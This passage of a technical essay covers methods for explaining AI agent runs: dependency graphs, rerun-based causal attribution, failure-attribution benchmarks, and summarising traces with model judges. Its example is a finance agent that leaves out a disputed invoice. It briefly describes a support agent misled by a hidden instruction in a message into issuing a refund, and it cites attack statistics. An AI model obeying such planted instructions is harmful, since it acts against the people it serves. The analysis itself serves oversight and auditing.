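Matching numbers is looser than AgentTrails' exact rule, which relies on identifiers. The expression contains no invoice number or file name, so the exact rule would not link it to the invoices. AgentTrails would treat 12,000 as a shared value, which is weaker evidence. Treating it as weaker makes sense because a number like 0.92 could also appear in an unrelated discount clause.

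A slice based on the whole context has the opposite problem, because it leaves nothing out. It contains the email and the disputed invoice, but also the instructions, the tool descriptions, the question, the other invoices and the rate. Nothing in the slice distinguishes the email, which may explain the result, from the description of the calculator.

Conventional programs have the omission problem too, as can be seen in Korel and Laski's example of a sorting program. Given the list (2, 4), which is already in order, the program never changes the second element. The slice for that element contains two of the program's 15 instructions, the one that reads the list and the one that prints it. If someone mistypes the comparison so that the program fails to swap the elements of (4, 2), the second element is wrong, but its slice still contains only those two instructions. The faulty comparison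 is outside the slice because its effect was to skip the swap.

Agrawal and Horgan note that a bug may be the absence of something from the slice, which a programmer can notice only after finding the slice. This suggests comparing the two slices for the finance run. Five items were in the context of model call 4 but not in the number-matching slice: the instructions, the tool descriptions, the question, the email and the third invoice. Comparing only items of the same kind narrows the list. The search returned three invoices, but only two are in the number-matching slice, and the manager needs to know about the third.

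Wang and colleagues define a similar test, which counts an item as omitted if it was available to the run but supports none of the claims in the answer. If a run collects 50 web pages and only four support the answer, the test flags the other 46, so someone still has to decide which omissions matter. No test of this kind can find an invoice the search never returned, because that invoice isn't in the trace.

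### Asking why, why not and what else

People can query the graph without drawing it. Aryan and Ekaputra, in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, built a small programming agent that stores its runs as graphs. The agent follows a flowchart in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes, and adds facts about actions, files and policy decisions to the graph as it works. It comes with query templates in SPARQL, a query language for graphs, and the user fills in the run or action of interest.

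The "why" template returns a run's actions in order, with the tool, status and file for each. A typical result lists a failed test run, a command blocked by a policy, a file edit and a passing test run. The query finds this sequence by following a link from each action to the one immediately before it. Aryan and Ekaputra call the result a causal chain, but by Wang and colleagues' definitions it shows only time order. For the finance run, the template would list the email search and the exchange-rate lookup as two links in one chain, so a backward slice is a better answer to "why €19,780?".

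The "why not" template looks for actions with the status "blocked" and returns the recorded reason, for instance "policy: no network commands". This is a good answer because the software that blocked the command recorded the reason at the time. But the query would return nothing for the third invoice, because no policy blocked it and the model just generated an expression that left it out.

Answering a manager who asks "why not €27,600?" takes another query, for invoices that model call 4 used but that the expression doesn't derive from. It would return the third invoice, which is marked "disputed". The manager would then know which invoice is missing and have a likely reason, though the graph would not show that the mark was the cause.

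The graph can also show what else a value affected. Aryan and Ekaputra's "impact" template finds other actions that used the same file. This can include too much, since two actions may use a file without affecting each other, and Aryan and Ekaputra acknowledge that the query doesn't model full dependence between parts of a program. A forward slice is more exact. Binkley and Gallagher explain in *Program Slicing* that it contains the statements a given value affects. If the rate service later corrected 0.92, a forward slice from the rate would lead to every figure that needs recalculating, including the following year's cloud budget if that calculation was in the same graph.

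Bond, David and colleagues (2024), in *Cognacy Queries over Dependence Graphs for Transparent Visualisations*, describe a system that can trace forward from an input to the results that used it, then back to the other inputs those results needed. In a chart of methane emissions, selecting the value 104.69 highlights one point on the original curve and three on a curve of moving averages. Tracing back from those four points adds four more emissions values. In the finance run, starting from the $12,000 invoice would lead forward to €19,780, then back to the other included invoice and the rate. Bond and colleagues note that such links show which inputs and outputs are related but don't fully explain how.

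Users don't have to write the queries. De Silva describes a framework that generates a library of questions in advance, each with its own query. A language model then runs the relevant queries and composes an answer from the results. The facts come from the graph, but the model chooses the queries and writes the text, so an answer can contain correct facts without addressing what the user asked.

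Such queries are fast, at least on small graphs. In a test on one small repair task, Aryan and Ekaputra measured median times of about 13 milliseconds for "why" and "impact" queries and 31 for "why not" queries. They have not yet measured how accurately the answers reconstruct what happened.

### Checking the edges

A set of edges can be judged by its precision, the share of its edges that are correct, and its recall, the share of all correct edges that it includes. Both measures require a reference set of correct edges. For example, careful investigation might establish that model call 4 depended on six of the eight items in its context: the question, the three invoices, the email and the rate.

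| Method | Edges found | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers | 3 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| Whole context | 8 | 6 | 75% | 100% |
| Whole context, with 30 irrelevant documents added | 38 | 6 | 16% | 100% |

The whole-context method looks good here only because the run is so small. The scores also change if the question is which items' content went into the expression, because the correct answer is then the two invoices and the rate. Matching numbers scores 100% on both measures, while the precision of the whole-context method drops to 38% even without the extra documents. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against giving a single accuracy figure for a graph that mixes logged links with judgements.

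Reference sets for agent runs are scarce. Wu and colleagues hand-annotated ten traces for AgentTrails, with 234 edges in total. They call their preliminary results promising but report no precision or recall, and a full evaluation is still under way. None of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogue has reference labels for more than two of the nine relations.

FALAT has been tested indirectly, on failed runs in which several agents worked together. It identified the decisive faulty step in 46.0% of automatically generated cases and 29.1% of harder, hand-crafted ones, compared with 37.3% and 17.0% for an earlier method using the same language models. These figures measure the whole procedure, so they don't show how many of its edges were right.

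When the model has written a program, changing the data is a more direct check. Piscitelli and colleagues test whether an expression still gives the right phrase when the numbers in the table are different, because an expression can be right by accident. For example, "add the first two invoices" and "add the invoices not marked disputed" both give $21,500. If the disputed mark is moved to the first invoice, the first rule still gives $21,500, but the second gives $18,000.

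A model call without a program is harder to check. An annotator can confirm that the expression took 12,000 from the first invoice by reading the trace, but has to rerun model call 4 without the email to find out whether it depended on the email.

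## Rerunning the agent to find which steps made the difference

Suppose an operator reruns model call 4 with a neutral email in place of the one about the credit. If the new expression includes the $8,500, the original email may have been why the model left it out. One rerun proves little, because a model can generate different text from the same input, but reading the trace more closely can't replace rerunning the call.

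### Why reading the trace isn't enough

The invoice may be missing because of the email, because of the word "disputed", or because the model lost track of the list after two items. The trace would look the same in all three cases.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who labels a finished run by reading it can't tell a cause of the result from something that merely occurred alongside it. In their example, drawn from a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks reached the agent through a response from a service it had called. Because 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, the high share isn't evidence that agents trust such responses too readily. After adjustment for the kind of attack, the odds ratio between services and local files was 1.15, with an interval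 from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that the route made any difference.

### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Most research on this problem asks which step made a run fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set this question as a task for language models and introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Checking whether a step meets that definition requires a rerun, but three experts chose the labels by reading the logs. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

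The best method for finding the step showed the model one step of the log at a time and was right 14.2% of the time. Showing the whole log at once worked better for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but worse for naming the step. On the shorter logs, it found the right step less often than picking one at random.

Scores have risen since then. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten methods under one setup and compared them with their own, which starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated content back through the log. Their method scored highest, at 46.7%. Comparing this with the 14.2% from 2025 overstates the gain, because the earlier figure is a plain average over four conditions, and in two of them the models didn't have the correct answer to the task. Luo and colleagues supplied the answers. With answers supplied and every log counted equally,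 the 2025 method scored about 20%. It scored 29% to 30% with the newer models that Luo and colleagues used, so better models account for part of the gain.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 50.0% in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, using a filter that first selects the 20% of steps that look least like those in successful runs. Long runs remain much harder. Luo and colleagues found a best score of 23.6% on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps, though this test did not supply the correct answers.

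A method can also score well because of where the labels tend to fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. Most failures in the paper's collection of customer-service runs were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early. By convention, an omission is labelled at the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. Replay found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

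The missing invoice resembles the other 530. The error could still be fixed after model call 4, since the model could have noticed the omission in call 5 and corrected the total.

### Comparing a correction with a placebo

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reading the trace with rerunning the system on 220 failed runs. A model that could search the full trace named the step human readers had labelled 30.3% of the time. When it could also rerun the system from suspect steps, it reached 33.3%. This may understate the value of reruns, because the score still measured agreement with the human readers. Having a complete record made a bigger difference, as accuracy fell from 30% to 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

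*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels. A model reads a failed run from the simulated back office of an online shop and proposes a replacement for one of the agent's actions. The software restores the shop to its state before that action, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

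Agents rerun from a random step with no correction still recovered 27.7% of the time, so the scores would be inflated without the placebo. The highest-scoring of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, beat the placebo by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Agreement with most other models on which step to choose was a poor guide to actual repair, with a rank correlation of 0.43 between the two.

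In one case, the agent had sent a customer an email that was missing required content. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five reruns, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two others went back to step 34 and looked up an order, and the agent then succeeded in three of five reruns, compared with none for the placebo. Changing either step could therefore rescue the run, so there may not be a single step that caused the failure. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and made things worse, with no successes compared with three for the placebo.

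Some methods lack such a control. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), the DoVer method accepts a correction if it succeeds in two of three reruns. If an agent had a 27.7% chance of recovering without help on each rerun, a useless correction would pass this test about 19% of the time.

A successful repair also doesn't prove that the replaced step was the original cause. Adding "include disputed invoices" to the instructions would probably fix the finance run, but the manager still wouldn't know why the model left the invoice out.

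### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026) describes a more general procedure in *Causal Agent Replay*. It treats a run as a causal model, in which each part depends on earlier parts and someone can change one part to see what follows. The run is written as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y].

Here s₀ is the starting state, aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ is the tool's result, and y is a score for the outcome between 0 and 1. The agent draws each action from a probability distribution π(· | sₖ), where sₖ is everything the model reads at that step. For the finance run, y can be 1 if the calculator's expression leaves out the third invoice and 0 otherwise. A simple rule can check this, which avoids the errors that scoring by a model would add.

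An intervention, written do(·), sets one part of the run by hand. The agent then decides everything that comes after it. Shah defines five:

| Intervention | What changes | In the finance run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The model draws its action again from the same context | Repeat model call 4 unchanged |
| Action | The operator chooses the action | Make the calculator add all three invoices |
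| Observation | The operator replaces a tool's result | Have the search return a different email |
| Context | The operator edits what the model reads | Change "disputed" to "open" before model call 4 |
| Policy | A different model takes over from that step | Use another model from call 4 onwards |

The basic procedure uses resampling:

1. Choose a step and keep every earlier action as recorded.
2. Resample the action at that step and let the agent continue to the end.
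3. Repeat this many times and calculate the share of bad outcomes.
4. Calculate how far that share differs from the original outcome, with a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Do the same for the other steps, and name the latest one whose interval excludes zero.

The last instruction, the point-of-commitment rule, is needed because resampling an early step makes the agent redo all the later ones too. Shah's example is a support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Resampling the lookup may change the outcome even if the lookup was irrelevant, because the agent then makes the refund decision again. Resampling the confirmation can't change the outcome, because the agent has already issued the refund. Under the rule, the point of commitment is the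 decision, the latest step where resampling could still have prevented the refund.

Resampling can only find decisions that might have gone another way. Suppose the finance model leaves out the invoice in 19 of 20 repeats of call 4. The share of bad outcomes is then 0.95, compared with 1 for the original run, and the difference could easily be zero. The procedure would find no point of commitment at call 4, even though the omission happened there. Mahale (2026) objects in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that if a model always repeats its recorded action, resampling shows zero effect however much the step matters, because no other action is tested. To learn why the model so reliably leaves out the invoice, the operator has to change what the model reads.

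### Testing the missing invoice

Suppose the operator reruns model call 4 under four conditions, 20 times each. The neutral email comes from the same supplier but only gives its office hours. The counts are invented.

| Context of model call 4 | Reruns that leave out the invoice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 19 of 20 | 0.95 |
| Neutral email | 6 of 20 | 0.30 |
| Status changed to "open" | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
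| Both changes | 1 of 20 | 0.05 |

Replacing the email lowers the share by 0.65, and changing the status lowers it by 0.10. Making both changes lowers it by 0.90, which is 0.15 more than the sum. The extra 0.15 comes from overlap between the two reasons. The model would usually leave out the invoice because of the email anyway, so the word "disputed" has little effect until the email is replaced.

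Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect by averaging each change's contribution over every possible order of the changes. Replacing the email contributes 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 if the operator does it first and 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 if the operator has already changed the status, so its share is the average, 0.725. Changing the status contributes 0.10 if done first and 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 if done second, so its share is 0.175. The two shares add up to 0.90, the whole joint effect.

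The sentence "It leaves out the $8,500 invoice because an email says it will be credited" makes a causal claim that needed testing. The reruns mostly support it, though the word "disputed" also played a smaller role. They show that the model's output changed when the email did, but not how the model used the email.

Twenty reruns are still a small sample. A common way to express the uncertainty in a proportion is the Wilson interval, which Causal Agent Replay also uses. For a share p in n reruns it is

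(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 6 of 20 it runs from about 0.15 to 0.52. That is well below the interval for the unchanged context, 0.76 to 0.99, so the email clearly matters. But the interval for the changed status is 0.64 to 0.95, and a drop from 19 to 17 could easily be chance. The 0.175 therefore looks more precise than it is. With 60 exclusions in 200 reruns, the interval for the neutral email would narrow to between 0.24 and 0.37.

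Causal Agent Replay uses Shapley values to divide credit between steps instead of between items in a context. Shah tested this on an artificial system whose outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. Each step looks fully responsible when it is judged alone with the other held at its bad action, so the blame adds up to about twice the real effect. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third. Their total was 0.909, and the true value was 0.91. The arithmetic therefore works on a system with a known answer, but Shah does not report a similar check on real agent runs, where nobody knows the correct division in advance.

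Joint effects do occur in working systems. In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that write software together. They introduced errors into the agents' intermediate outputs and reran the rest of the process. In 78.8% of cases, changing the chosen programming language affected the correctness of the final code only in combination with another change.

The result also depends on what the operator replaces the email with. Using a neutral email tests what the original contributed compared with an uninformative message. Deleting the email leaves an empty search result, which might itself make the model cautious or lead it to search again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies agents that search for documents by deleting one of ten results, rerunning the agent from that point, and attributing any change in behaviour to the missing document. That inference is valid only if the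 agent behaves as before when all ten results are present. Rerunning the agent with nothing removed can check this.

The same idea works for a single answer from one model call. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes ContextCite, which removes random combinations of passages from a model's context, then fits a simple linear model to estimate how much each passage contributed, with most contributions set to zero. An ordinary linear fit to the four shares in the finance example gives 0.725 for the email and 0.175 for the status, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods can differ when there are more than two items. Because ContextCite covers only a single answer, it doesn't show whether a passage changed the outcome of a whole run.

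### Keeping later chance events the same

When an operator resamples a step and lets the agent continue, the later steps involve chance too. The effect that Causal Agent Replay measures includes fresh random draws at all of them. Mahale calls this the marginal effect and compares it with an effect under common random numbers, in which the later steps reuse the draws from the original run:

marginal effect of step k = E[Y | new action at k, new draws afterwards] − y

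common-random-numbers effect of step k = E[Y | new action at k, original draws afterwards] − y

E stands for the average over many reruns, Y for the outcome of a rerun and y for the original outcome. To compare the two, Mahale uses an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1. Steps 0 and 2 are coin tosses that affect nothing. Step 1, a retrieval, is also a coin toss. Step 3, a tool call, copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise produces the opposite value. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the original run the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

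| Step | Role | Marginal effect | Common random numbers | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Affects nothing | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Affects nothing | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Step 0 does nothing, yet its marginal effect is as large as step 1's. Resampling step 0 also redraws the retrieval, and the outcome then averages 0.5 instead of 1. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal in every run of this chain, so more reruns wouldn't help. With common random numbers, the retrieval keeps its original draw when the operator resamples step 0, so the effect is exactly zero.

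To measure a step's direct effect, we change that step and hold all later steps at their recorded actions. Half of the retrieval's effect is direct, and the other half comes from changing what the tool call does. Estimating the direct effect can mean studying an unlikely run. If the retrieval changes to 0 and the tool call stays at 1, the system would produce that combination only 10% of the time.

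Common random numbers have a weakness too, because they can hide a step's direct effect. Suppose the tool call did the opposite of the retrieval in the original run. If the tool call reuses its draw, it will do the opposite in every rerun. One of them is always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is always 0.5 and the retrieval's total effect is exactly zero. The retrieval's direct effect in these runs has a size of 0.25, but an equal and opposite effect through the tool call cancels it. This happens in about one run in ten.

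An auditor who finds a zero can't conclude that the step did nothing, because opposing influences may have cancelled out. Mahale gives a practical example in which a retrieved document supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. The two influences cancel exactly only if they are equally strong, which is probably rare outside an artificial chain, but partial cancellation could still make an important step look minor.

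Mahale also applied two rules for naming the responsible step to 60 runs of the chain. The point-of-commitment rule named the tool call every time. The other rule, which picks the step with the largest effect under common random numbers, named the retrieval in 52 runs and the tool call in the other 8. Both rules are valid, but they identify different things. The tool call is where the outcome became fixed, and the retrieval is the step whose own action made the most difference. In the finance run, someone who wants to add a check before the total is final needs to know about model call 4, while someone who wants to know what misled the model needs to know about the email. Anyone who names "the step responsible" in an explanation should say which of these they mean.

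Common random numbers are harder to use with a real language model. The model picks each token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and each possible token occupies a share of that range equal to its probability. A different email changes the probabilities and shifts the boundaries between tokens, so the same random number may pick a different token. In simulations with a modest difference between the two sets of probabilities, Mahale found that reusing the number picked the same token between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on the number of possible tokens and how evenly the probabilities were spread. A method called maximal coupling raised this to 82% in every case, but it requires the probabilities from both runs at every token. Mahale has not yet tested any of this on a language model or a deployed agent.

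### Whether a rerun recreates the original

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, doesn't guarantee identical output. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 distinct outputs. The outputs first diverged at the 103rd token. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. With software whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

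Operators who use a provider's servers usually can't control this. Shah reports that a model run locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, replays exactly. For hosted models, Causal Agent Replay relies on many reruns and reports how often a replayed action matches the recorded one.

The rest of the system has to match too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed list of actions instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. When they restored each state five times with the same seed, the five copies always matched one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state didn't include the original run's position in its sequence of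 random numbers. Once they saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original.

So checking reruns against each other isn't enough, because they can all share the same error. Checking only the final result can also fail, since in this experiment it was the same in every condition, even where the steps in between differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone making a causal claim about an agent's history to report how closely an unchanged rerun matches the original. They note that several existing methods, including Causal Agent Replay, don't report a measured rate.

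In the finance example, the 20 reruns with the recorded context are this control. If only 8 of them had left out the invoice, either the original result was partly luck or the reruns differed from the original run, and the operator would have to find out which before testing the email. If a provider rejects edited histories that contain encrypted reasoning, the operator can remove the reasoning from all four conditions. This makes the comparison fair, though a low count in the control might mean that the reasoning had mattered.

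### Tools and cost

Rerunning model call 4 on its own is safe, because the operator can stop as soon as the model has generated its expression. Letting an agent continue is riskier, because one that issues refunds or sends emails might do so 20 more times. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real ones with side effects out of scope. Mahale proposes labelling every tool by whether it is safe to repeat, so that the replay software can block the unsafe ones and record that it did.

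Replaying saved tool results avoids side effects, but only until the agent does something new. If the neutral email leads it to search for a credit note, the trace has no saved result for that search, and the live system's data may have changed since the original run. Liu and Li conclude that text history alone can't recreate hidden state, irreversible operations or changing external services. Canale and Soulis avoid these problems by building an entirely simulated shop. Before each test, their software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result exactly matches the recorded one.

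The number of model calls grows quickly with the length of the run and the number of items tested. The four conditions in the finance example take 80 calls. Resampling each of the run's five model calls 20 times and continuing to the end takes 20 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 300 calls. For a run with 100 model calls, the same procedure takes 101,000. Testing every combination of the eight items in the context of call 4 would take 2⁸ × 20 = 5,120 calls. Causal Agent Replay reduces the computation needed for Shapley values by sampling only some of the possible orders within a fixed budget, which widens the intervals. Lyu and colleagues skip combinations that seem unnecessary from their analysis, because a single run of the systems they study can use 10,000 tokens.

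Reading the record of a run takes much less computation than rerunning the agent. Luo and colleagues' method uses about 22,000 tokens to diagnose a LongRCA run, fewer than many single reruns of a long task would use. An operator can therefore use a model's diagnosis or the dependency graph to choose candidate steps, and rerun the agent only to test those. For the €19,780 total, comparing the two backward slices had already pointed to the third invoice and the email. But a cause that the first reading missed may then go untested. If the company's instructions to the model included "report confirmed costs only", that line might explain why the email had so much influence, but none of the 80 reruns changed it.

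## Writing a summary from the record

The finance run is short enough to read in full, but most people who ask about an agent's result will never open the trace, and even a patient reader couldn't get through a long one. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) worked with some traces that, with summarising instructions added, exceeded 250,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels.

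A language model can turn such a trace into a page of clear prose, but the page may leave out what matters. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank human-written summaries of documents and talks against those of five leading models from early 2026. The human summary ranked higher 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the comparison. Raters found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but thought two of the models wrote more coherently. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

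### Three procedures

The simplest procedure is direct prompting, in which a model reads the raw trace and writes an explanation in a single call. The model has to work out what happened and decide what the evidence supported within that call, so nobody can inspect these intermediate judgements.

Form filling adds a fixed report form, with entries for each step and each part of the task. One model call fills in the whole form, and another turns it into prose. The model has to commit to an answer for every item, but its answers can still be false.

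A staged pipeline builds the report in pieces and checks them before writing any prose. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for developers. Its first stage rewrites the trace as a table of thoughts, actions and observations and shortens long entries. Later stages diagnose each run and combine the diagnoses into a report on many runs. If the first stage cuts an important line from an email, the later stages can't recover it.

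### Building the report before the prose

The pipeline of Vineis and colleagues is meant for end users, and works in six stages:

1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of steps. It keeps tool inputs, which the agent wrote, separate from tool outputs, which came from outside.
2. A model splits the user's question into requirements that someone could check one at a time. For the finance run these might be "find the third-quarter cloud invoices", "find the exchange rate", "add up the spending" and "answer in euros".
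3. At each step, a model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled and what evidence the trace contained for them. Every proposal needs a pointer to a specific place in the trace.
4. Software discards proposals whose pointers are missing or of the wrong kind.
5. Software compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence, gives each requirement a label and records what changed since the previous step.
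6. A model, the narrator, writes the explanation. Its instructions allow it to use only what is in the report.

We infer what the agent "treated as settled" from its next action. When the agent sends the calculator an expression containing the exchange rate 0.92, it is treating that rate as settled. This describes the agent's behaviour without claiming anything about what the model believed.

Evidence can be internal or external. Internal evidence is text the agent produced, such as a note to itself or a tool input. External evidence comes from tools. For behaviour and for both kinds of evidence, the report follows one rule:

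xₜ(r) = satisfied ⇒ suppₓ(r) ≠ ∅

Here xₜ(r) is the status of requirement r at step t, and suppₓ(r) is the set of pointers that support it. Without at least one valid pointer, a requirement can't have the status "satisfied" and stays "open".

The rule makes a false statement easier to find, but doesn't prevent one. Software can reject a pointer to a step that doesn't exist, or a tool input offered as external evidence. But looking up the pointer doesn't show whether the passage supports the requirement. The pipeline has an optional check for that, which relies on judgement and can be wrong.

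### Eight labels

A requirement is either treated as settled or not, and each of the two kinds of evidence is either present or not, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations. The examples below all use the requirement "find the exchange rate".

| Treated as settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | The service returned 0.92, and the agent noted it and used it |
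| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | The agent wrote "the rate is about 0.92" from memory and used it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | The service returned 0.92 and the agent used it |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | There is no rate yet, and the agent is still looking |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent used a rate that appears nowhere earlier in the trace |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | The agent noted a rate, then carried on as if it had none |
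| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | The service returned 0.92, but the agent searched for a rate again |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | The agent had the rate from both sources and still searched again |

In the last four rows, the agent's behaviour doesn't match the evidence. "Ungrounded" is probably the most worrying label, because it marks something the agent accepted without any recorded basis. "Missed external evidence" may mean only a wasted search, but it would also apply if the agent told the manager that no exchange rate was available after the service had returned one.

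Vineis and colleagues count "self grounded" as a match, which makes sense when the agent has worked something out from its own notes. But a rate the agent recalled from memory also counts as a match if the agent wrote it down first, so an auditor who wants figures from real sources should treat this label as a warning too.

A larger problem is that the missing invoice might get no warning label. In the evaluation, the pipeline drew up all the requirements from the user's question before looking at the run. The manager's question doesn't mention disputed invoices, so the list might contain "add up the spending" but not "decide whether the disputed invoice counts". The calculator's output could then serve as external evidence for the total, even though the invoice was left out. The framework can also add requirements that emerge during a run, which might catch the omission. Vineis and colleagues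 don't claim that their labels show whether the final answer is right.

### How the procedures compared

Vineis and colleagues tested the three procedures on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools or by combining facts from several documents. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, throughout and allowed up to 20 attempts at each output.

Direct prompting produced no summary for 99 of the traces, or 18.1%. Form filling produced no report for 14, and the pipeline produced one for every trace. Some of direct prompting's failures happened because the trace was too long for the researchers' free plan, so a model that accepts longer inputs would probably fail less often.

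A human annotator read 32 original traces and completed the same form for each as a reference. The pipeline's reports matched 81.6% of the reference entries on average, compared with 6.1% when a single prompt asked the model to complete the form. An entry counted as wrong if any part of it differed from the reference, including the evidence cited. Under this rule, 74% of the single-prompt reports scored zero, though some of what they contained may have been true. The form was also designed for the pipeline. The gap therefore shows that a model can't reliably fill in this form from a single prompt, but it doesn't show that a model can't understand a trace.

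The pipeline's score also depended on what the record contained. It scored 0.904 and 0.842 on traces from two agents whose tool calls were visible, but 0.644 on published traces that mostly contained the agent's reasoning.

People also rated the finished summaries, giving a positive overall rating to 97% of the pipeline's summaries, 55% of those based on form filling and 31% of the 26 direct ones. They gave 46% of the direct summaries the lowest rating for faithfulness to the trace but thought 73% contained the essential information, so a summary could seem complete and still be inaccurate. Most of the form-filled summaries accurately described the form they came from, but the form was often wrong or incomplete.

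These results are encouraging, but the 32 traces came from only 12 questions. Question answering also has clearer goals than much of what agents do, so an agent that spends a day editing software may be harder to summarise. A stronger model might also do better with a single prompt.

### Can a model judge the summary?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often ask another model to judge summaries. This model can rate them far too highly. In the study by Vineis and colleagues, both people and a model judge rated 23 of the direct summaries. The judge rated 83% of them positively overall, compared with 22% for people. Of the 18 summaries that people rated negatively, the judge also rated three negatively.

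Yang and colleagues saw the same leniency. Across 12 combinations of system, model and task type, their judge gave every report a higher score than human experts did, averaging 85 out of 100 to the experts' 66. It still picked the same winner as the experts in each of three task types. Liu and colleagues found that model judges, like people, ranked human summaries above model ones once each judge's scores for its own summaries were excluded. A judge may therefore be useful for comparing two systems even when its scores are too high to show that either is good enough.

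A checked report can help a judge find errors. When Vineis and colleagues gave their judge the pipeline's report, it rejected 14 of the 16 summaries that people considered unfaithful to the trace. But their figures imply that it also rejected about 20 of the 70 that people accepted. The test also favours the pipeline, because the judge checked rival summaries against the pipeline's own account of the run.

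Checking one sentence at a time narrows the task. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that its most accurate judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. At that rate, a page of 20 sentences would have two or three disagreements.

Checking a summary sentence by sentence doesn't reveal what it omits. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with clinical notes based on consultation transcripts. They paired each flawed note with a correct version, which the judges should have scored higher. Eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Asking explicitly about missing information helped little, because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine.

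Omissions are also common. *OmitEHR* (2026) reviewed model-written summaries for 25 hospital admissions and reports an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary, each confirmed by at least one clinician.

Fox and colleagues caught more omissions by first listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether the note contained each one. The best of the eight original designs had flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of correct notes. One prompt that used the list flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct ones, so it still missed most of the flawed notes.

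*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead changes a fact in the source trace and measures how much less probable the same summary becomes. If changing $8,500 to $7,300 hardly affects the probability, the summary probably doesn't mention the amount. The method scored 0.76 to 0.83 at telling complete summaries from incomplete ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adjusting for the effect of rewording alone lowered the score to about 0.6. Someone also has to choose which facts to test.

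Whether a judge "agrees with humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with those of two groups. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so their ratings weren't just noise. An operator who plans to rely on a judge should therefore test it against people who know the work, such as accountants for the finance agent.

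### Two summaries of €19,780

Here is a bad summary of the finance run:

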